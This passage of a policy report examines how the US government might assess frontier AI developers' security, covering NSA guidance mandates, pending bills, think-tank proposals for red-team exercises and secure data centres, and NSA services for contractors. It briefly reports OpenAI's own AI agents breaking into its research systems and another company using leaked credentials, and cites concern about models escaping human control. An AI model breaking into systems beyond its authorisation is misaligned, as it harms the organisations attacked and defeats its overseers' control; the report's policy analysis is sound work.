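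Under section 6601, the NSA Director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with companies, researchers and other agencies, and may give them computing resources for the work. The provision for computing resources is new, and the law covers sabotage, which the House bill did not. The law doesn't repeat Young's list of specific topics, such as protecting weights, vetting staff and controlling network access, but the NSA can still cover them.

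It is not publicly clear whether the NSA has issued the guidance. The law requires the Director to "publish" it but lets the Director choose its recipients and classification, so the agency could comply with a classified document that only a few companies see. The law also sets no deadline and, unlike the two bills, requires no progress reports. The lack of an announcement would therefore be weak evidence about whether the guidance has been issued.

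### A duty to write guidance is not a power to assess

All three texts place their requirements on the NSA Director. If the NSA failed to write the guidance, the intelligence committees could demand an explanation or cut its budget, but a developer that ignored the guidance would face no penalty. Even H.R. 3919, which would have required the NSA to visit facilities, would not have required any company to let it in. To give an agency the power to assess developers, Congress would have to separately authorize it to demand records or entry and set penalties for companies that refuse, because a duty to give advice doesn't include those powers.

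Stopping at guidance has some advantages. Engineers may speak more openly to an adviser than to an inspector who can punish their employer, and an auditor or a large customer could later use a good public standard. But guidance only works if companies want the help. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and organisations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits. They were mainly worried about models that escape human control, but they also complained that lawmakers cannot see whether companies keep their own security commitments, a complaint that applies equally to the theft of model weights.

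### What the fiscal 2027 bills would add

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or S. 4615, would expand the NSA's support for AI developers without giving it authority over them. The committee approved a text in May. Section 701 would have the NSA's AI Security Center start a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence with AI companies about foreign attempts to break into their networks, copy their models or sabotage their systems. The programme would overlap with the threat intelligence sharing that NSPM-11 already allows, but a future president would find it harder to cancel a statute than NSPM-11.

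The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the recipients as frontier AI developers, but the bill covers only those that provide services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. This limit could matter to Anthropic, which the administration banned from the Pentagon in February 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Parts of the NSA have used Anthropic's models since then, so the company would probably still qualify.

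The pilot's entry criteria come closest to a security assessment. The NSA could consider the "maturity" of a company's cybersecurity before admitting it, which would require learning something about the company's defences. But the NSA would mainly need to know whether the company can keep the shared intelligence secret, and the company might store that intelligence on a different system from its model weights. The bill also provides for audits of how companies handle the intelligence. It prohibits treating participation as a certification or using the programme to set standards for AI development.

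As a result, the NSA has the most reason to exclude companies with poor security, which most need the warnings. The committee tried to make participation attractive. The government would have to keep any information that companies provide out of public records, and the NSA could not choose participants in a way that gives one company a commercial advantage over another.

Section 704 would have the AI Security Center open a test-bed where outside researchers could examine unreleased commercial models, if the vendors agree. The NSA would then give the vendors guidance for voluntary fixes. The testing might uncover ways to attack a model, but researchers would learn little about the developer's own network because they would be working in the test-bed. The section seems partly out of date, because it requires the NSA to use resources provided under the revoked Executive Order 14110.

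Section 710 would require the NSA to evaluate whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is good enough at identifying flaws in AI. US agencies use this process to decide whether to disclose the software flaws they find or keep them for their own use. The evaluation would matter more if the NSA tested AI labs, because its testers might find weaknesses that its spies would like to exploit elsewhere. Developers would want to know the result before inviting the NSA to test them.

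The House has its own bill, H.R. 9624, also called the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced on 20 July that it had passed the bill, which would "codify and expand" the role of the AI Security Center and strengthen requirements to share information about AI threats. The center already has a basis in statute, so expanding its role would matter more than codifying it. Rick Crawford, the committee's chairman, said the bill would equip the intelligence agencies for threats from adversaries, with a strong focus on "the global AI race".

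These provisions may depend on the defence bill. Congress passed last year's intelligence act as one of eight divisions of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* has four divisions, none for intelligence, so negotiators would have to add one to pass an intelligence act this way again.

The House and Senate have little time to agree on a final defence bill. They had not done so by mid-November, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over military spending and Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected the defence bill and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Help for AI labs could therefore fail because of disputes unrelated to AI.

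### The House committees' November report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They mostly examined how American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models, but they also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The chairmen write that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the American models' outputs.

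Two of the report's five groups of recommendations, "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" (the longest) and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", bear on developers' security. Both are closer to the Senate's intelligence-sharing pilot than to an inspection programme. Committee recommendations are not binding until Congress acts on them.

An assessment limited to RAND's measures against weight theft might miss distillation through customer accounts, so the assessor would also need to examine how the company detects fake accounts and suspicious patterns of use.

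### Proposals for compulsory testing

Several proposals would impose duties on AI developers, though most are more clearly about testing models than protecting them. The main bill of 2026 is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act*, which has been with House committees since 23 July. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

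Private organisations would carry out the assessments, licensed and overseen by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them would count as a "critical safety incident", and the under secretary would receive incident reports. The under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. How closely the audits examined a company's defences would probably depend on those requirements.

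Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defends the bill as narrow. He says it focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and leaves start-ups alone, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. That limit is also sensible for a security regime, because few companies have model weights that a leading intelligence service would spend years trying to steal.

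The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte that addresses security assessment more directly. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, audit the measures that protect model weights. But the office mostly audits federal programmes, and at the upper RAND levels it would need the same classified help as a commercial auditor.

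A 2025 bill goes further in compelling companies, but its aim is to evaluate their models. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to join an Energy Department evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials would learn a lot about the models but perhaps nothing about the developers' security. An older bill, S. 5616 in the previous Congress, addressed that security more directly, with one section on cybersecurity standards for frontier developers and another on enforcement and penalties. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

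Senate leaders were also negotiating requirements for AI developers in September. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist who said the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof of reasonable precautions and to send government auditors to test companies' products. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts "to verify and test models". John Thune, the Republican majority leader, thought Congress could add guardrails without hurting America's position in the AI race. Testing products and models would not obviously include testing a company's internal network.

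Anthropic has circulated its own draft law. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine both the lab and its models, CNA reports, and the lab could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Developers would also have to "maintain a robust security programme", a company spokesperson said in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Because evaluators would examine the lab as well as its models, their reviews could cover security. But Anthropic has an interest in proposing rules it can accept. The draft would also let only Commerce ask a judge to halt a model and bar every other agency from suspending one, so an NSA finding that the weights were badly protected could not lead directly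 to a halt.

Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has already published principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, which suggests he would veto new rules, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

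## What have researchers and think tanks proposed?

Researchers outside government have proposed much more than Congress has. Several want agencies to test labs' security, and some want the government to build its own data centres for the most sensitive models. Their proposals describe what the agencies should do in much more detail than which laws would allow it. Most of the proposals date from 2025, and the government has since adopted some of the milder ideas through NSPM-11, which offered labs threat intelligence and joint exercises.

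### Help on request

The mildest proposals assume that companies want to be secure and need only government help to get there. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article published before the July 2025 Action Plan, focuses on models that developers are still testing or use only internally. A thief could use such a model to speed up AI research, or could weaken US export controls on chips by distilling the model's abilities into smaller, cheaper ones.

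The article recommends that CISA, the NSA and the FBI publish detailed voluntary guidelines and keep them current, much as US health authorities do for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Intelligence agencies would look for foreign operations against developers and warn the companies, in classified briefings if necessary. No agency would test a company's defences. The article suggests security requirements, worked out with industry, only for models that American companies store or train abroad. Export control law gives the government power over those models that it lacks over models stored or trained in the United States.

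The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) is more ambitious about standards. The think tank wants NIST to write security standards for model weights equivalent to RAND's SL4 and SL5, and others for algorithms and training data. These would provide the precise standard that certification needs. But in its security recommendations, the institute doesn't name anyone to check whether labs meet the standards or propose requiring labs to try to meet them.

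The institute also suggests a pilot programme for sharing threat information with AI developers, modelled on either the Energy Department's scheme for electricity companies or CyberSentry, in which CISA monitors the networks of infrastructure operators that agree to it. The CyberSentry model would involve the government much more closely, because an agency that monitors a lab's network traffic is in effect assessing its defences every day. Developers might object to this monitoring even if they accepted warnings from CISA.

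Both proposals would have the president name AI a critical infrastructure sector, and both rely heavily on civilian agencies that have been losing capacity. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, lists the dissolution of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major breaches, and the backlog and funding problems at CISA and at NIST's database of software flaws. Still, giving advice takes fewer resources than testing, and an agency could start with the few companies that matter most. A bigger weakness is that the least secure labs may not ask for advice, a problem with any voluntary scheme.

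### Security in return for permits and power

The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank that works on innovation policy, proposed using labs' need for electricity to get them to accept security conditions. In its submission on the Action Plan, it recommended "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build AI data centres of at least 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The government would speed up environmental permits, move the builders up the queue for turbines and transformers, and help finance power plants. In return, the companies would commit to security strong enough to resist state attackers.

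The institute would start from existing standards, including the Pentagon's highest certification level for contractors and the strictest level for cloud services that hold unclassified government data. It concedes that these don't fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers, so the government would also help the builders and operators directly with security design, staff screening, monitoring and penetration testing (simulated break-ins). The institute doesn't say which agency would carry out the tests, or whether a company that did badly would lose its permits.

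This bargain answers the complaint that security slows a lab down, because a lab that accepts the conditions gets its data centre sooner. A company could refuse and build elsewhere at the normal pace. The government would also have less leverage once the data centre has power, unless the agreement lets officials withdraw some benefit later. And because the conditions apply to data centres, they would do little to secure a lab's office software.

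The legal basis for the zones is partly solid. The institute cites the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his reporting rules. Lawfare, a website on national security law, considered the act and two other statutes that might let a president impose a vetting process, and dismissed the other two fairly easily. The Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, argues in a brief that Biden stretched the act, which earlier presidents had used for tangible supply and production crises. A shortage of electrical transformers would fit that use, but weak passwords at a lab probably wouldn't. The zones could survive Mercatus's objection if the government used the act only to speed up construction and got the security commitments by contract.

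The institute also wants the Defense Department to build and run a pilot AI cluster at SL4. In March 2025 it wrote that no AI training data centre had reached that level, though it thought one could within a few years. Through a pilot, government staff would gain experience operating such a site, which would be more useful to a future assessor than another set of guidelines.

The same think tank has since warned explicitly about the danger of creating a powerful regulator. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) sets five tests for policies on automated AI research. One is that a policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never arrive. Another is that it should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. The compute zones would do fairly well on both, because the country would get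 power plants whether or not the risks arrive, and nobody would gain the authority to forbid a model.

### Compulsory standards

For Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, bargains and disclosure rules are too weak. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, compares leading labs to private nuclear facilities and proposes three tiers:

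- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, with minimal public disclosure.
- Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish information and carry out safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for weights and new algorithms.
- Developers of high-risk models would have to use secure data centres that the government audits. Their staff would need federal vetting and clearances, and a new classification system would treat the models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets.

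The tiers depend on what a model can do, such as whether it can plan strategically or keep to its goals when someone tries to interfere. Officials would therefore have to evaluate models before they knew which labs to audit. The NSA's "covered frontier model" test would provide only a small part of that evaluation, since it measures only hacking. Arnold leaves the thresholds to a White House task force of lab executives, independent scientists and officials, including some from the intelligence agencies and CISA. He doesn't say who would audit the labs or what law would give the auditor access. He wants the FBI's counterintelligence division, which pursues foreign spies inside the United States, to work with the NSA on its guidance for labs.

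The top tier would also cover more models now than Arnold may have intended. His criteria include usefulness for both civilian and military purposes, and models sold to the public in 2026 can hack into real organisations. A company would struggle to sell subscriptions to a model that was treated as a state secret.

Clearances would be another serious obstacle, because they normally require US citizenship. The Institute for Progress reports that most researchers in the US with AI doctorates were born abroad, and it asks for both faster visas and staff screening in the same submission. Arnold's rule might keep out some spies, but it would also remove many of the people who build the models. Screening that does not depend on citizenship would exclude far fewer of them but offer less protection.

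*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) borrows from bank supervision. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The framework cites the example of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which stations staff in weapons factories to oversee work as it happens. An examiner based at a lab would learn much more about its practices than one who visited once a year. However, the hazard levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so examiners would check protection against theft only if the agencies included it in the required safeguards.

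The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, is the clearest recent proposal to make NSA testing compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

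The reviews would be capability evaluations, examining whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A lab could pass them even while a foreign intelligence service was copying its files. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument applies even more strongly to testing a lab's defences against spies, which his bill, as reported, doesn't include.

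The bill would also let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a similar clause in another framework, under which CAISI would evaluate models before release, because such a requirement binds a company only as far as the agency's capacity allows. But it also noted that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That seems right for security assessments, at least at the upper RAND levels, because a private industry would have to build up a staff with security clearances to serve a handful of customers.

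Compulsory access would also increase the risk of theft from government systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* recommends that only vetted teams in agencies such as the NSA and CISA have access to unreleased models. An agency could inspect a lab's defences without a copy of the weights, but the inspection would produce a list of the lab's weaknesses, which the agency would have to guard just as carefully.

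### Government red teams and government buildings

The most detailed plan comes from Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of model weights. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes that the National Security Council and the White House science office lead a national effort over two to three years to make SL5 protection possible. He divides the work into five areas:

- Software: The NSA and CISA would develop better ways to check AI companies' code and pass them on to the companies. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would fund tools that rewrite insecure code or prove mathematically that software does what it should.
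- Hardware: Agencies would help chip designers use tamper-resistant technology that the government has sometimes kept to itself. CISA or CAISI would run sites for attacking AI hardware, and the Commerce Department would trace where components come from.
- Personnel: CISA and the Pentagon's security-clearance agency would design screening for staff with sensitive access. Nevo says this may need exceptions to employment law, for which nuclear regulation offers a precedent.
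- Facilities: The government would build highly secure data centres.
- Integrated operations: Intelligence agencies would report on threats to AI systems, and government red teams would attack those systems.

The red-team proposal comes closer than anything else in these plans to a full security assessment by intelligence agencies. Every quarter, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would run "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. They would exploit software flaws unknown to the makers, break into buildings, deceive employees, and test what a rogue insider could do with a real employee's login. The proposal reflects a shared view that commercial testers cannot match state techniques.

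He doesn't estimate what this would require. If each of the roughly five frontier labs had one such system, quarterly exercises would mean 20 state-grade operations a year, and the agencies would need to staff them with people they also need for spying. Even then, a lab that withstood exercises lasting a few weeks would have good evidence that it meets SL4 but only weak evidence that it meets SL5.

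Realistic tests would also worsen the conflict that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is meant to settle, between disclosing software flaws so they can be fixed and keeping them secret for use against foreign targets. An agency that uses an undisclosed flaw in a test may no longer be able to use it against those targets, so it might keep its best methods out of the tests, and the lab would not know.

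Nevo proposes developing the facilities in stages. CAISI and the Defense and Energy Departments would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including what legal authority it would need. They would then build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that was found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories.

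Nevo leaves open whether companies would have to use any of this. His aim is "optionality", meaning having the tools ready in case AI becomes critical to national security. The government could then require their use, reward it or leave it voluntary. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that security slows research, because tools don't slow labs that don't use them. But it is in tension with Nevo's view that the market won't produce enough security. If he is right, labs will be slow to adopt expensive tools voluntarily, and the government would need to decide in advance what would make adoption compulsory. The exercises already seem to presuppose some compulsion, because Nevo would mandate quick repairs of critical weaknesses, though he doesn't identify a power to do so.

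Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI go furthest. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how the government could back a national project to build AI far more capable than people. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab staff, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators, and visited data centres with some of the operators. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. The national project would need a new data centre designed for security from the start, and would work alongside offensive operations to disrupt rival projects abroad.

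Their evidence is hard to assess. Some of it is public, such as the prosecution of a former Google engineer for taking AI trade secrets. The more alarming parts come from anonymous insiders, who told the Harrises that state hackers were regularly stealing leading models' weights, and the published report is partly redacted. Arnold's account of the labs' weaknesses draws largely on the same report, so the two proposals do not provide independent evidence. RAND counted far fewer leaks, but it included only those that had become public.

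Harris and Harris leave open whether the government might hire the labs as contractors for the project or nationalise them. Only a contractor could decline the work. Either way, the state would become responsible for the security it is supposed to check. Intelligence agencies have lost secrets of their own, as RAND noted, so a government project would need an outside assessor at least as much as a private lab does. Harris and Harris call for strong oversight, but they are mainly concerned with who commands a superintelligent system.

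Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* gives the best reason to be wary of this path. He accepts that the security risks are real and that the state will take more control, but he fears that the government will drift, through hurried decisions, into putting frontier AI "in the hands of the intelligence community or capricious political appointees". He wants security measures that spread some power around. A quarterly red-team exercise that reports to several bodies could do this, whereas keeping the most capable models in a government-owned building would concentrate power almost by design.

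### Do labs really spend too little on security?

Nevo and the Institute for Progress both justify state involvement on economic grounds, arguing that a lab underinvests in security because other people bear most of the loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that a measure costs a lab $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious theft by five percentage points. If the theft would cost the lab $500 million, the measure saves it $25 million a year on average, so the lab won't buy it. If the theft would also cost the rest of the country $5 billion, the measure is worth $275 million a year in total, and the country would want the lab to buy it.

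Nevo gives the example of sabotage, in which a foreign state might plant a hidden flaw in an AI system to exploit in wartime. The developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. Theft is a less clear case, because a developer also loses when a competitor sells a cheap copy of its model. But it would lose little if a foreign military quietly used the copy.

Competition makes the problem worse. The Institute for Progress argues that a lab that spent enough to stop China's best hackers would risk falling behind its American rivals. Each lab might then want all of them to be secure without wanting to go first. Neither Nevo nor the institute estimates the sums involved, so their argument shows that spending is probably too low, but not by how much.

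Nevo also notes that, when he wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These were published minimums, so the companies may have been doing more in practice. Both examples predate the break-ins of 2026.

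Harris and Harris think most lab executives underestimate foreign espionage. But a former OpenAI researcher told them that OpenAI's leaders understand it and "don't care", because they wouldn't lose their jobs over poor security, while they could lose everything by falling behind. He called this a guess. A classified briefing might change an executive's mind if Harris and Harris are right, but if the researcher is right, only a reward or a penalty will help.

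According to Arnold, the labs, their lobbyists and innovation-minded policymakers argue that labs already have good reasons to protect themselves, because they want to avoid both Chinese domination and technical disasters. He answers that commercial companies can't defend themselves against a determined state. That may be true, but it concerns ability more than motive. A company could be very keen to stop a foreign intelligence service and still fail, in which case it would need help, but perhaps not orders.

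The events of 2026 give the reply some support. In April OpenAI said it was bringing in outside partners to test its defences and treating insiders as a major concern, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). In November, though no law required it to, OpenAI announced that Cathedral, the start-up that had got into Anthropic's systems weeks earlier, would help to attack OpenAI's systems. Under the White House accord, leading AI companies have also promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and a committee to judge compliance should meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report.

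But much of this spending followed embarrassment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) describes improvements that OpenAI announced after its own AI agents broke into its research systems and into another company, partly by using login details leaked online. A quiet theft by an intelligence service would cause no such embarrassment, so it would not prompt the same repairs. The improvements also show effort, but not what level of attacker OpenAI could now withstand.

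OpenAI no longer claims that incentives are enough. In October 2026, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require frontier developers, and the companies that host and deploy models, to secure the systems they control. A large company may like rules that burden smaller rivals. The request also fits the argument about competition, since a lab that wants to spend more on security has good reason to want its rivals to do the same.

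The underinvestment argument is therefore strongest where the attacker is a state. Labs already have their own reasons to keep out criminals and competitors, so if they leave leaked passwords in use, they are probably being careless rather than making a calculated choice. Defences at SL4 and SL5 cost far more and mostly protect other people, so few companies would pay for them unprompted. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*. They call labs' security "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision", and look to the president to act on it. That view is easier to defend for SL4 and SL5 than for ordinary security, which companies can manage and should pay for.

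The other half of the reply is that state demands slow research. Nevo accepts that there is a trade-off, and government intervention can certainly be disruptive. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. That was not a security assessment, but a lab will remember it when deciding whether to let officials in. How much an assessment would slow a lab depends on the requirements attached to it. A quarterly test might occupy the security team but leave researchers mostly alone, while requiring clearances for all staff or making new methods state secrets would slow nearly everyone.

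### The proposals by the four questions

The proposals are clearest about who should do the work and vaguest about legal authority. None of them specifies how many cleared testers the government would need, so the cost of the more ambitious plans is hard to estimate. In the table, "not stated" means the proposal does not answer the question.

| Proposal | Who would assess? | Under what legal authority? | With what capacity? | Could the company refuse? |
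|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cipher Brief: help on request | Nobody; CISA, the NSA and the FBI would write guidelines | Not stated; advice needs little | More government experts; no numbers | Yes |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: help on request | Nobody named; NIST would write SL4 and SL5 standards | Presidential instructions to agencies | Specialised expertise rather than more staff; no numbers | Apparently yes |
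| Institute for Progress: security in return for permits | Government penetration testers; agency not stated | Defense Production Act and other existing powers | A Pentagon pilot cluster at SL4; number of testers not stated | Yes, by giving up faster permits and finance |
| Arnold: compulsory standards | Government auditors; agency not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No, for high-risk models |
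| American AI Security Act: compulsory tests of models, not of defences | The NSA | The bill itself, with Commerce Department rules | 30 days per model, with a possible 30 more | No, but it could release the model if the government missed its deadline |
| Nevo: red teams and government facilities | The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA | Not stated for the tests; a study would examine it for the facilities | Quarterly exercises and tens of billions of dollars for data centres; number of testers not stated | Left open: required, rewarded or voluntary |
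| Harris and Harris: national project | The government, as the project's backer | Depends on whether it hires the labs or nationalises them | A new high-security data centre | As a contractor, yes; if nationalised, no |

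## What does the NSA already offer private companies?

The NSA provides free security services to about a thousand private companies through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. A branch of that center, the AI Security Center, works on protecting AI systems. Both exist mainly for the military and its suppliers, and companies join by choice.

The NSA set up the Collaboration Center in December 2020 to help protect military suppliers, known as the "defence industrial base", from foreign hackers, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. The NSA (2024) counts more than 100,000 of these suppliers. Many keep sensitive but unclassified military information on their own networks. The agency argues that a small supplier facing a foreign state's hackers alone is in a "fundamentally unfair fight".

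### Who can join

To sign up, a company needs an active Department of War (Defense Department) contract or subcontract, or access to the department's non-public information. SC Media reports that the agency's legal powers largely restrict it to contractors and national security systems, which is why other companies can't sign up.

According to the NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, a company enrols by sending an email and signing a simple form once NSA staff have checked that it qualifies. Commercial providers then help it set up the services, sometimes in less than 30 minutes, and the department pays. The company can take one service or all. It doesn't have to tell the center about break-ins, though its military contracts may require it to report them elsewhere.

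These terms make it easy for companies to agree to enrol, but they limit what the NSA learns. A company that wants only one service doesn't have to open the rest of its network to inspection, and enrolment doesn't lead to a finding about whether its defences are good enough.

By fiscal 2024, apparently the latest year with published totals, the center had more than 1,300 industry partners, and 1,000 companies, about 1% of the defence industrial base, had enrolled in its services for contractors. The low share doesn't mean the NSA would struggle to add the frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and commercial providers do much of the work.

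### What the services do

The first service filters requests to the Domain Name System, the internet's address directory. A computer usually looks up a site's numerical address in this directory before it connects to a website, or before malware on it contacts its operator. The NSA's filter compares the site's name with lists of known malicious sites and blocks the connection if it finds a match. Some of the lists come from commercial firms and some from the NSA's own intelligence. The center's programme blocked more than 3.4 million threats for just over 20 suppliers to the US military in Europe, 3.2 million of them directly because of information from the NSA. The agency's intelligence therefore seems to add a lot, although these figures don't count separate attacks, because one infected computer can make the same request many times.

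The filter is weaker against an attacker who sets up a new site for a single operation or sends stolen files through an ordinary cloud service. The filter also gives the NSA data on participants' requests, which the agency analyses to learn how states target them. A lab's requests would show which outside services its staff and machines use, and some labs might not want an intelligence agency to know this.

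The second service, attack surface management, uses commercial scanners to list the company's systems that anyone can reach from the internet and check them for flaws and bad settings. The company then gets a report that ranks the problems by severity and by whether attackers are already exploiting them, according to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center (DC3, 2024). The NSA's services had found over a million network vulnerabilities by December 2023, according to its brochure *National Secure Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2023). The scans would help a lab that had forgotten to update a server. They might not find flaws in programs that other companies run for the lab, and Cathedral got into Anthropic's data through flaws in commercial programs.

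Threat intelligence is the service that would be hardest for a commercial firm to copy. NSA analysts share unpublished warnings with a company's security staff over a secure channel, and the staff can reply with questions and findings. In fiscal 2024 the center had more than 800 such channels with its partners, with around 35,000 exchanges over them. In one case it helped a partner discover that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, was targeting an American security company that supplies software to the military. A similar warning about a lab's supplier could be very valuable if the lab acted on it.

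The NSA added automated penetration testing in 2024. A participating company runs an AI-powered platform that tries to break into the company's internal network as an outsider or a malicious insider, with or without a working login. After the company fixes a flaw, the platform repeats the attack to check the repair. Companies in a small pilot found more than 25,000 flaws in their internal networks and quickly fixed thousands of the serious ones. The NSA says the service is for small businesses, but in 2024 it planned to extend it to any interested contractor that qualified, so it is unclear whether a company as large as OpenAI could use it.

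The Collaboration Center also has some experience certifying products. In fiscal 2024, it certified 72 commercial components for protecting national security systems. But it did not certify the companies that made them, and a company with poor security can still make a secure product.

### Do frontier developers qualify?

Several frontier developers almost certainly qualify as defence contractors. In spring 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access to AI*. That work seems to require either a contract or access to non-public information. A developer that supplied a model through another company's military contract might also qualify as a subcontractor.

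Anthropic was not part of that announcement, and its eligibility is less clear. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, Defense One reports. Although the NSA is part of the Pentagon, it obtained exceptions and uses Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally. If that arrangement involves a contract, Anthropic seems to meet the published conditions, but officials might still hesitate to enrol a company that their own department calls a risk.

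Neither the NSA nor any frontier developer appears to have said publicly whether a developer has enrolled. A developer might well see little need for the filter and the scans, since it can buy similar products and has its own security team, so the unpublished intelligence would be the better reason to join.

Contractors can also get help from elsewhere in the Pentagon. DC3's list of services for them includes "adversary emulation", which analyses how vulnerable an organisation is to particular attackers. This sounds closer to a red-team test than anything the NSA offers, but the description refers to the design of the organisation's network, so part of the analysis may be a review of that design rather than a test of the live network.

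Much of this help is meant to protect the Pentagon's information. The NSA's brochure advertises that its services help companies meet federal security requirements in areas such as risk assessment and the protection of communications. A lab that kept military files on one well-guarded system and its model weights on another could satisfy its military customer without making the weights any safer. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 offers "willing" AI companies support similar to that for defence contractors, but it is broader because its purpose is to secure the AI technology itself.

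### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the director of the NSA, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, according to Associated Press' *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). The NSA gave it three aims:

- to detect and counter foreign threats to AI that national security systems might use
- to form partnerships with those who sell or use AI for military and intelligence work
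- to develop good practice, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for AI security.

The office is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. Trump signed an order in late September 2026 that told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*).

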